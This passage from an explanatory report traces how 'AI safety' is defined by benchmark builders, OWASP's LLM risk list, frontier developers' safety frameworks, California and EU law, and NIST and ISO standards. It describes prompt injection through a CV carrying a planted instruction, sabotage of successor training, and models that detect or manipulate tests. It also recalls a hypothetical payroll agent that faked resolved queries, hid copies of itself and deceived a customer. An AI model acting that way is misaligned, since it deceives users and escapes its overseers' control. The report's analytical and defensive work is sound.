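Some of the people who build safety benchmarks doubt that a good score shows a model is safe enough for a company to use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark builders between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom were working in industry at the time. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and the study's recruitment notice gave misinformation and hate speech as examples of unsafe behaviour.

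The interviewees in industry tested their own companies' running systems with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and with user logs and feedback, rather than with published benchmarks. These internal tests informed real decisions and kept changing. One interviewee said that a benchmark score had no clear consequences, except that a company could say its product was okay. He saw many published safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign.

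Benchmarks also go out of date. Published test prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on those particular questions. Language and circumstances also change. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of health misinformation would not cover. Yet only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had meant to maintain his but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it.

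Experts disagree about what counts as harmful. The interviewee who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. To get consistent labels from his experts, he had to organise training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another interviewee thought benchmarks should record such disagreement, since stereotypes differ between parts of the world. Disagreement also affects guardrails, because their classifiers are trained on labels. If two psychiatrists disagree about a message, there may be no correct label for it, and a filter's detection rate partly measures how often it agrees with whoever did the labelling.

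Five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, cannot represent the field, and Li and colleagues present the work as an early snapshot. Still, these five had good reason to defend benchmarks, which makes their doubts more credible. Those doubts apply even more to a payroll firm, whose users ask about overtime and sick pay and seldom send prompts like those in a hazard benchmark. Internal tests would suit its product better, but companies rarely share them, so each firm has to build its own and outsiders cannot check the results.

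### The security list that dropped alignment

Software developers were already used to learning about risks from short lists, such as the Top 10 for web applications that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has published since the early 2000s. In spring 2023 Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, started a similar list for applications that use large language models. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book, he writes that he had ChatGPT summarise research papers, gave it examples from the web list and asked it for a draft in the same format. He then sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the original Top 10, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

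The first draft of OWASP's list, as reported by ReversingLabs, included "Inadequate AI alignment" as its seventh risk. The entry covered models whose objectives and behaviour did not match their intended use, which comes close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment. OWASP (2023) had removed the entry by version 0.5, published in July, and the list now included "Excessive Agency". Under that entry, OWASP advised that language models should not police themselves and that developers should build controls into the surrounding software.

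| Risk | First draft, 2023 | Version 1.1, 2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Inadequate AI alignment | 7 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Excessive agency | Not listed | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Overreliance, later misinformation | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The change suited the readers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*, Wilson says he wrote for software developers trying to embed a language model in their own applications. Those developers cannot retrain a rented model to have better objectives, but they can limit what it is able to do.

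By October 2023 nearly 500 experts had joined the project, proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. OWASP's version 1.1 (2023) lists three possible causes of excessive agency: too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The payroll assistant would have too much functionality if it could send emails but only needed to answer questions. It would have too many permissions if it could edit payslips that it only needed to read, and too much autonomy if it could change an employee's bank details without anyone's approval. The remedy for each cause doesn't depend on whether the model is mistaken, manipulated or misaligned.

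OWASP's top risk, prompt injection, is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. One example in version 1.1 is a CV containing an instruction to recommend the applicant. If the payroll firm's ranking tool reads the CV, it may praise the candidate regardless of the CV's other contents. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and does not reliably keep them apart. OWASP therefore told developers that the model itself had no fool-proof way to prevent prompt injection. It advised them to give the model only the access it needed, mark outside text as untrusted and have a person approve important actions.

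The next edition, called the 2025 list, came out in November 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported that leaks of sensitive information had risen from sixth place to second. Misinformation replaced overreliance, though Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security* notes that the new entry only partly covered the old one. The change of name shifted the focus from people trusting a model too much to the model's output.

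For the edition released in August 2026, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' opinions with incident records. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

The two sources differed most on misinformation. Practitioners had voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP moved it up only two places, to seventh. OWASP says the danger has grown because software increasingly acts on a model's answers. Besides misleading a reader, as one misled Moffatt, a false answer may now trigger a payment or a change to a company's code.

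Prompt injection showed the reverse pattern. It stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes the low count to teams that work hard to prevent attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count could also be low because the danger is overestimated. The voters came largely from the security profession, and since OWASP (2024) announced its first sponsors, the project has taken money from companies that sell AI security products. These are reasons to want more than one year of incident data, though they don't prove that the ranking is wrong.

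Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and the vote largely matched the incidents on this risk. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Wilson said that AI was moving from generating content to acting autonomously, and that security teams should assume it would "sometimes fail or be fooled". OWASP now also distinguishes models that serve as components of an application from models that act on their own, which it covers in a companion list for agents. For excessive agency, the component list still recommends giving the model fewer tools and narrower permissions. A developer can follow all of that advice without considering the model's goals.

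## 2023 to 2026: frontier developers and lawmakers define a separate kind of safety

In September 2023, while OWASP's volunteers were still working on their list, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which dealt only with catastrophic risks. The policy defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within eight months. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies had one by the end of 2025.

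These documents are called frontier safety frameworks. In them, a company describes which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for those abilities, and what it will do if it finds them.

### How a test leads to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels. To define them, staff work out how a model might contribute to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need. A model reaches one level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Other levels concern cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

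Before the first release of a new frontier model, testers run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each level. They may give it extra tools and computing time, since people outside the company could do the same. They also set an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the level, so that staff have time to respond.

If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess the danger and plan safeguards. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and fixing jailbreaks. If the model has reached the critical level, the team must also write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

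The payroll firm's guardrail also compares a score with a threshold, but it scores one message at a time. DeepMind's testers want to know what the model could help anyone do, including someone who has stolen it and removed its filters.

The method is closer to the engineers' analysis of the rotating blade, which also starts from a harm and ends with a safeguard. But IEC 61508 sets numerical failure rates, whereas DeepMind uses words such as "severe" and "acceptable" and acknowledges that its assessments are partly subjective. DeepMind may also consider whether a competitor's model already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards.

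### Misalignment as sabotage

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of frameworks, *Published company policies*, which lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as current. This version took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

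A system meets the misalignment threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. It must also be plausible that the system could carry out sabotage, deliberate or accidental, that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

For now, Anthropic expects this danger mainly inside AI companies. A model that does much of a company's work could interfere with the training of its successor, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe. Later, the threshold might also apply to systems used in governments and other high-stakes settings.

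Anthropic recommends that any developer whose systems meet the threshold make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple, because the systems may not be capable enough. As they improve, the developer will probably need some combination of limits on what the systems can reach, reviews of their code, monitoring of how staff use them, tests of whether they could commit sabotage undetected, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive people. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because such tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early.

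Anthropic commits to less for its own models. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. It expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that oversees its public mission asks for one.

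The payroll agent that closed queries without answering them would not meet this threshold. It was misaligned and had access to salary records, but nothing it did could make a global catastrophe more likely. A model with the same habit of faking results might well meet it if it were testing Anthropic's next model. An ordinary company that read the policy for guidance on its own agents could reasonably conclude that only AI laboratories needed to worry about misalignment.

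### Low marks and weaker pledges

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the novelty of the technology cannot fully explain the low scores.

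Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Safeguards against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and companies mostly described research they might pursue in this area. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the frameworks have since changed. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also led the earlier proposal that the criteria were based on.

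The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, which may make the world less safe. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it does not.

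Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer accepted it, no developer would have to be the first to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risk. The index's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause at danger thresholds. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and existential safety was the industry's weakest category. Several reviewers were already strongly concerned about advanced AI, which may have made them grade more harshly, but anyone can check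 their finding about Anthropic's pledge by comparing the two versions of the policy.

The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalised companies that let customers download their models. It told Axios that businesses could add the safety controls their circumstances required. That approach leaves companies like the payroll firm to add more of the controls themselves.

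Some changes strengthened the frameworks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its approach to misalignment exploratory and had no explicit criteria for accepting that risk. The April 2026 version added a level called "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. DeepMind must then reassess the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal uses. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement overall but its governance section thin, and noted that much still depended on the company's own judgment.

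### Where the law stops

Lawmakers have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's governor signed SB 53, the first US state law on frontier AI safety, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

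AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train one. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

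A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
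- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new models. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

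Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines may give companies little reason to improve the wording the reviewers criticised.

The runaway payroll agent from the earlier example hid copies of itself and deceived a customer, but it injured nobody. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some deception that greatly increases catastrophic risk, but only if the model is deceiving its frontier developer. Nobody would therefore have to report the agent, although frontier developers fear the same behaviour in a more dangerous setting. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but this one would probably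 not qualify.

California's lawmakers limited the law because they wanted to monitor the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. One way they can show that they comply is to follow the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of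 control. They must also give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are compulsory. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

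A company that modifies another company's model could become its provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the payroll firm trained a rented frontier model further on a few thousand pay queries, it would use a tiny fraction of that amount. The firm would still have separate duties under the AI Act for a tool that ranks job applicants, but those duties would not include testing for loss of control.

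### Six companies at the White House

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes "super intelligence" as simply the president's preferred name for AI.

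Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) critically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

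In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan names SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
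| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, published risk summaries, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
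| White House accord | Six named companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

All three rules focus on the companies with the most control over how a model is trained. This makes sense for misalignment, but a software company may be the first to see a model misbehave in its product, and none of the rules requires it to tell the developer.

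### From safety to security

Governments also renamed the institutes they had set up to test advanced AI. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new focus left out biased outputs and discrimination, which Fearnley and Habli had found in an earlier description of the institute.

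In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its priorities also shifted towards the risks of cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The British institute continued to research misalignment under its new name. But the new names made the official language less useful to a company whose safety programme had grown out of fairness work. A reviewer who found that the payroll firm's hiring tool marked down mothers could no longer cite either institute's name or stated priorities to call the problem a safety failure.

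### What the developers' own words emphasise

Frontier developers use "safety" more broadly on their websites than in their frameworks. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results from each, 75 documents in all. They analysed how the companies described safety and whom the companies made responsible for it.

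The documents covered bias, misinformation and misuse as well as bioweapons and deceptive models. They often compared AI with nuclear power or aviation. Google explained misalignment using the example of a cleaning robot that was told to remove visible dirt quickly and hid it under the carpet. The companies said they shared responsibility with governments, developers and users, but rarely made clear who would face the consequences when someone was harmed. They supported some regulation, though Anthropic wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible.

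Under shared responsibility, the payroll firm could have to answer to an injured cashier while its supplier has promised only to keep improving the model. De and colleagues studied public statements, not contracts or disputes, so they cannot show how often that happens. Their starting idea of safety was also broad and included inclusion, equitable access and accountability, so it is unsurprising that they found the companies' version lacking.

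The study excluded Microsoft because most of the company's documents were aimed at business customers. This made sense for a study of consumer chatbots, but it removed the documents most likely to show how a supplier explains safety to ordinary companies.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Forms of the word "ethics" appeared in only 16 of the articles, and only once in 11 of those.

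| Word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

In 2022 OpenAI's articles mentioned "alignment" almost as often as the broader term "safety". In 2024 they mentioned "safety" about 17 times as often as "alignment". OpenAI also changed the label on one 2023 article, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

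These are raw counts, so some of the increase may reflect more writing overall. An article can also discuss discrimination without using the word "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant "ethics-washing", which usually means using ethical language to improve a company's reputation without changing what it does. Word counts are poor evidence of ethics-washing, particularly for a company that hardly used the word "ethics", but they better support the conclusion that "safety" had become OpenAI's general term for almost everything that could go wrong.

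### Who decides which risks count

Some critics object more to who decides how important catastrophic risk is than to the study of it. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), which De and colleagues cite, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because AI operates within societies and institutions. They want many more people, not only technologists, to help decide which harms matter. The frameworks partly support this objection, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a cashier who depends on the payroll assistant has no part in either decision.

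Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh object to treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found much work on practical problems with existing systems, such as models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a narrow definition misrepresents the field and could put off people who want safer AI but do not share the more extreme fears. Their review probably understates work on misalignment, since frontier laboratories often publish outside peer-reviewed journals. It still shows that a developer who works on reliability can reasonably claim to work on AI safety.

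Khlaaf's objection comes from safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed the word "safety" while replacing established limits on risk with weaker ones of their own. Stelling and colleagues found that no company came close to properly defining its risk tolerance, which supports part of this criticism.

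Frontier researchers reply that engineers in older industries could learn from accidents, whereas a single failure of a very capable AI might be irreversible. They also have too little experience of such failures to calculate reliable rates. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective measures and those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

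The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest official statement of that evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for the most serious loss-of-control scenarios, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. But those systems were getting better at working autonomously, and more of them could distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release.

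This evidence justifies testing for loss of control before anyone can show that it is likely. It also exposes a weakness in the frameworks, which depend on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

The report does not claim these are the only risks that matter. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel was considering broader questions. Dividing the work between expert panels is reasonable, but a product manager who reads only the *International AI Safety Report* could easily think bias is no longer a safety issue.

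The two sides also overlap. Nelson was a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, Kasirzadeh belonged to its writing group, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had asked practitioners in 2022 about engineers' hazard methods, was one of its core writers. Their involvement suggests that researchers can take loss of control seriously and still dispute who should define safety, though it does not mean that they accept the frontier developers' priorities.

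Other experts rank the risks differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems among the most pressing concerns because they are already causing harm. It says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks, including loss of control, are not understood well enough. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and make sure people can still take over or shut the system down.

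## 2023 to 2026: what standards bodies ask of any company

California's frontier law and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply mainly to companies that train very large models. Standards bodies set no computing-power threshold, so a payroll firm that rents a model can use their documents just as Google can. The main documents are voluntary, but they are the closest thing an ordinary software company has to an official account of AI safety.

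### One trait among seven

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and standards, published a guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system should also do its job accurately and dependably, withstand attacks and recover from failures, protect privacy, and treat people fairly. Its makers should share information about it and answer for its results, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its output means.

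NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not produce "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". This is close to the safety engineers' definition in IEC 61508, and NIST advises companies to learn from safety work in transport and healthcare. A wrong answer about sick pay that sends a cashier back to work too early would be a safety failure under this definition. A hiring tool that marks down mothers would instead fall under fairness, which NIST treats separately.

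One practice on the framework's safety page addresses part of alignment researchers' worry about loss of control. NIST recommends that people be able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that deviates "from intended or expected functionality". But a company can prepare to switch a system off without investigating why it went wrong, and NIST does not distinguish between a system that breaks and one that pursues the wrong aim.

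NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, within the law and the rules of its industry. Its one firm limit is that if severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks. This is stricter on paper than Anthropic's current policy on pausing, because it makes no exception for what competitors are doing. But the framework is voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether a risk has become catastrophic.

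In its framework, NIST acknowledges that the developer of a pre-trained model and the company that deploys it may see different risks, and that the developer may not reveal how it measured them. NIST concludes that everyone involved shares responsibility, but it does not say how to divide it. This leaves the payroll firm in much the same position as the frontier developers' own statements do.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

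NIST groups the work into four functions. The right-hand column of this table shows what the payroll firm might do for a customer-support chatbot.

| Function | What NIST recommends | What the payroll firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, roles and a risk tolerance, keep a list of AI systems, plan how to retire them | Name the person who can switch the chatbot off |
| Map | Describe the system's purpose, users and setting, and estimate how likely and how large each effect is | Note that customers will ask about tax deadlines and act on the answers |
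| Measure | Choose tests for the mapped risks, starting with the most significant, and record what nobody can measure | Compare 200 answers with the official rules |
| Manage | Reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and monitor the system after launch | Send questions about deadlines to staff and review complaints every month |

Under Measure, a company tests for the risks it identified under Map, and its responses under Manage follow from the same list. It therefore has no reason to test for a risk that nobody wrote down under Map. Nothing in the four functions would prompt an employee to consider whether the chatbot had learned to please customers at the expense of the truth. If an employee did raise that worry under Map, the framework would give the company a sensible way to deal with it.

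### Twelve risks for generative AI

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a companion document that applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile describes twelve risks and links each to one or more of the seven characteristics.

| Risk | What it covers | Linked to "safe"? |
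|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements, or hallucinations | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Yes |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal or sensitive data | Yes |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the resources that models consume | Yes |
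| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse results for some groups, overly uniform output | No |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted distrust, emotional entanglement | Yes |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Yes |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | No |
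| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, intimate images of adults without consent | Yes |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | Yes |

NIST links ten of the twelve risks to "safe". A leaked home address therefore counts as a safety matter even if nobody comes to harm, although this fits poorly with the definition in the 2023 framework. Within 18 months of that framework, NIST had broadened the word in roughly the way Fearnley and Habli describe, but not to include bias, the harm that companies' responsible-AI staff had focused on for years.

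NIST does not list misalignment among the twelve risks. The word occurs once, in an appendix, where NIST says that acceptable-use policies can reduce risks from misuse, inappropriate repurposing and "misalignment between systems and users". There it seems to mean a poor fit between a tool and the people who use it.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft of the profile had come closer to the alignment researchers' meaning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent NIST a response in June 2024. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) quotes the draft as mentioning "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration. MIRI wanted misalignment to have its own category, partly because it can arise without any human interacting with the system. The category would include deception,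 power-seeking and other behaviour in which a system acts as if its goals differed from its developers'.

NIST did not add the new category but, oddly, still trimmed the old one. The final text omits the phrase that MIRI quoted, and what remains under human-AI configuration is almost exactly what MIRI had proposed to keep there after moving misalignment to the new category.

Several of MIRI's practical suggestions have close counterparts in the final profile. Both documents recommend warning systems for when a company starts using a model in a new domain, and reviews of guardrails when circumstances are unfamiliar. NIST thanks its commenters only as a group, so the text doesn't show whether it took the wording from MIRI.

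In one of these pairs, MIRI wanted companies to evaluate a system regularly "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures", while the final profile recommends that they evaluate "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". MIRI's version is about the AI system itself getting round the safeguards, but NIST's is most naturally read as a warning about people who attack the system, which is how a security team would understand it anyway. Both documents also say that companies should be able to deactivate a system when necessary, but only MIRI's adds that they may have strong economic or social incentives not to.

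### Was misalignment too speculative?

NIST says the profile covers risks for which evidence already existed and leaves out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems. This is a reasonable rule for a document that companies are supposed to use, because a firm with a support chatbot has limited time and was certain to face hallucinations in 2024.

But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. The profile includes weapons information, though NIST reports that recent studies found language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. It also acknowledges that existing tools lacked some of the abilities it describes. The severity of a weapons attack might justify an exception, but MIRI made the same argument about misalignment, which it said could threaten human survival.

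MIRI conceded that the systems of the time lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. It also gave an already familiar example, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it predicts they want to hear. Mild misalignment therefore belonged on the list at least as much as help with weapons did. A short entry on sycophancy would also have given ordinary companies a form of misalignment to look for in their own products.

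The omission matters because the profile is so detailed. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 distinct measures for reducing AI risk, collected from 13 documents. The profile supplied 203 of them, more than any other document. A company could work through all 203 without checking whether a model deceives the people who test it. A general list of controls can include the subject. The *Unified Control Framework*, another of the 13 documents, links a control for validating alignment to the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

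Saeri and colleagues also found that the documents used the same terms to mean different things. "Red teaming", for instance, can involve many methods and many kinds of threat, and there is little agreement on who should do it. Two companies that both report red-teaming their chatbots may have done different work, and possibly neither looked for anything an alignment researcher would call a safety problem.

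### What NIST is revising

NIST is now updating the 2023 framework. The framework's web edition notes that the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These changes concern the responsible-AI side of the framework. If NIST made the same cuts to the generative AI profile, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts would be affected most.

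NIST has also been drafting new guidance, most of it about testing, documentation and security. A preliminary profile on cybersecurity and AI covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for the documents that companies publish about their AI.

A draft from August 2026 may be more useful to ordinary companies. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that lets an organisation build tests for its own purposes, instead of a single test for everyone. The payroll firm could use it to measure how often its chatbot flatters customers, but the firm would have to choose that objective itself, as with the 2023 framework.

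### A standard for running a process

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, in December 2023. It prescribes how an organisation manages AI but does not set an error rate or any other level of performance for the AI itself. Organisations of any size can adopt the standard, whether they develop AI or only use it.

A company first decides which parts of its business and which AI systems the arrangements will cover. It assesses the risks and chooses how to treat them. It also carries out an impact assessment, which considers how a system could affect individuals, groups and society as well as the company. The company compares its choices with the controls, or specific safeguards, listed in an annex to the standard. The company must then audit itself, have its managers review the results and correct what has gone wrong. An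 outside certification body can check all this and issue a certificate.

Another annex of the standard lists safety as only one of several objectives an organisation might pursue, alongside others such as fairness, privacy and security. It also mentions the level of automation as a possible source of risk, so a company could choose to consider loss of control as part of that risk.

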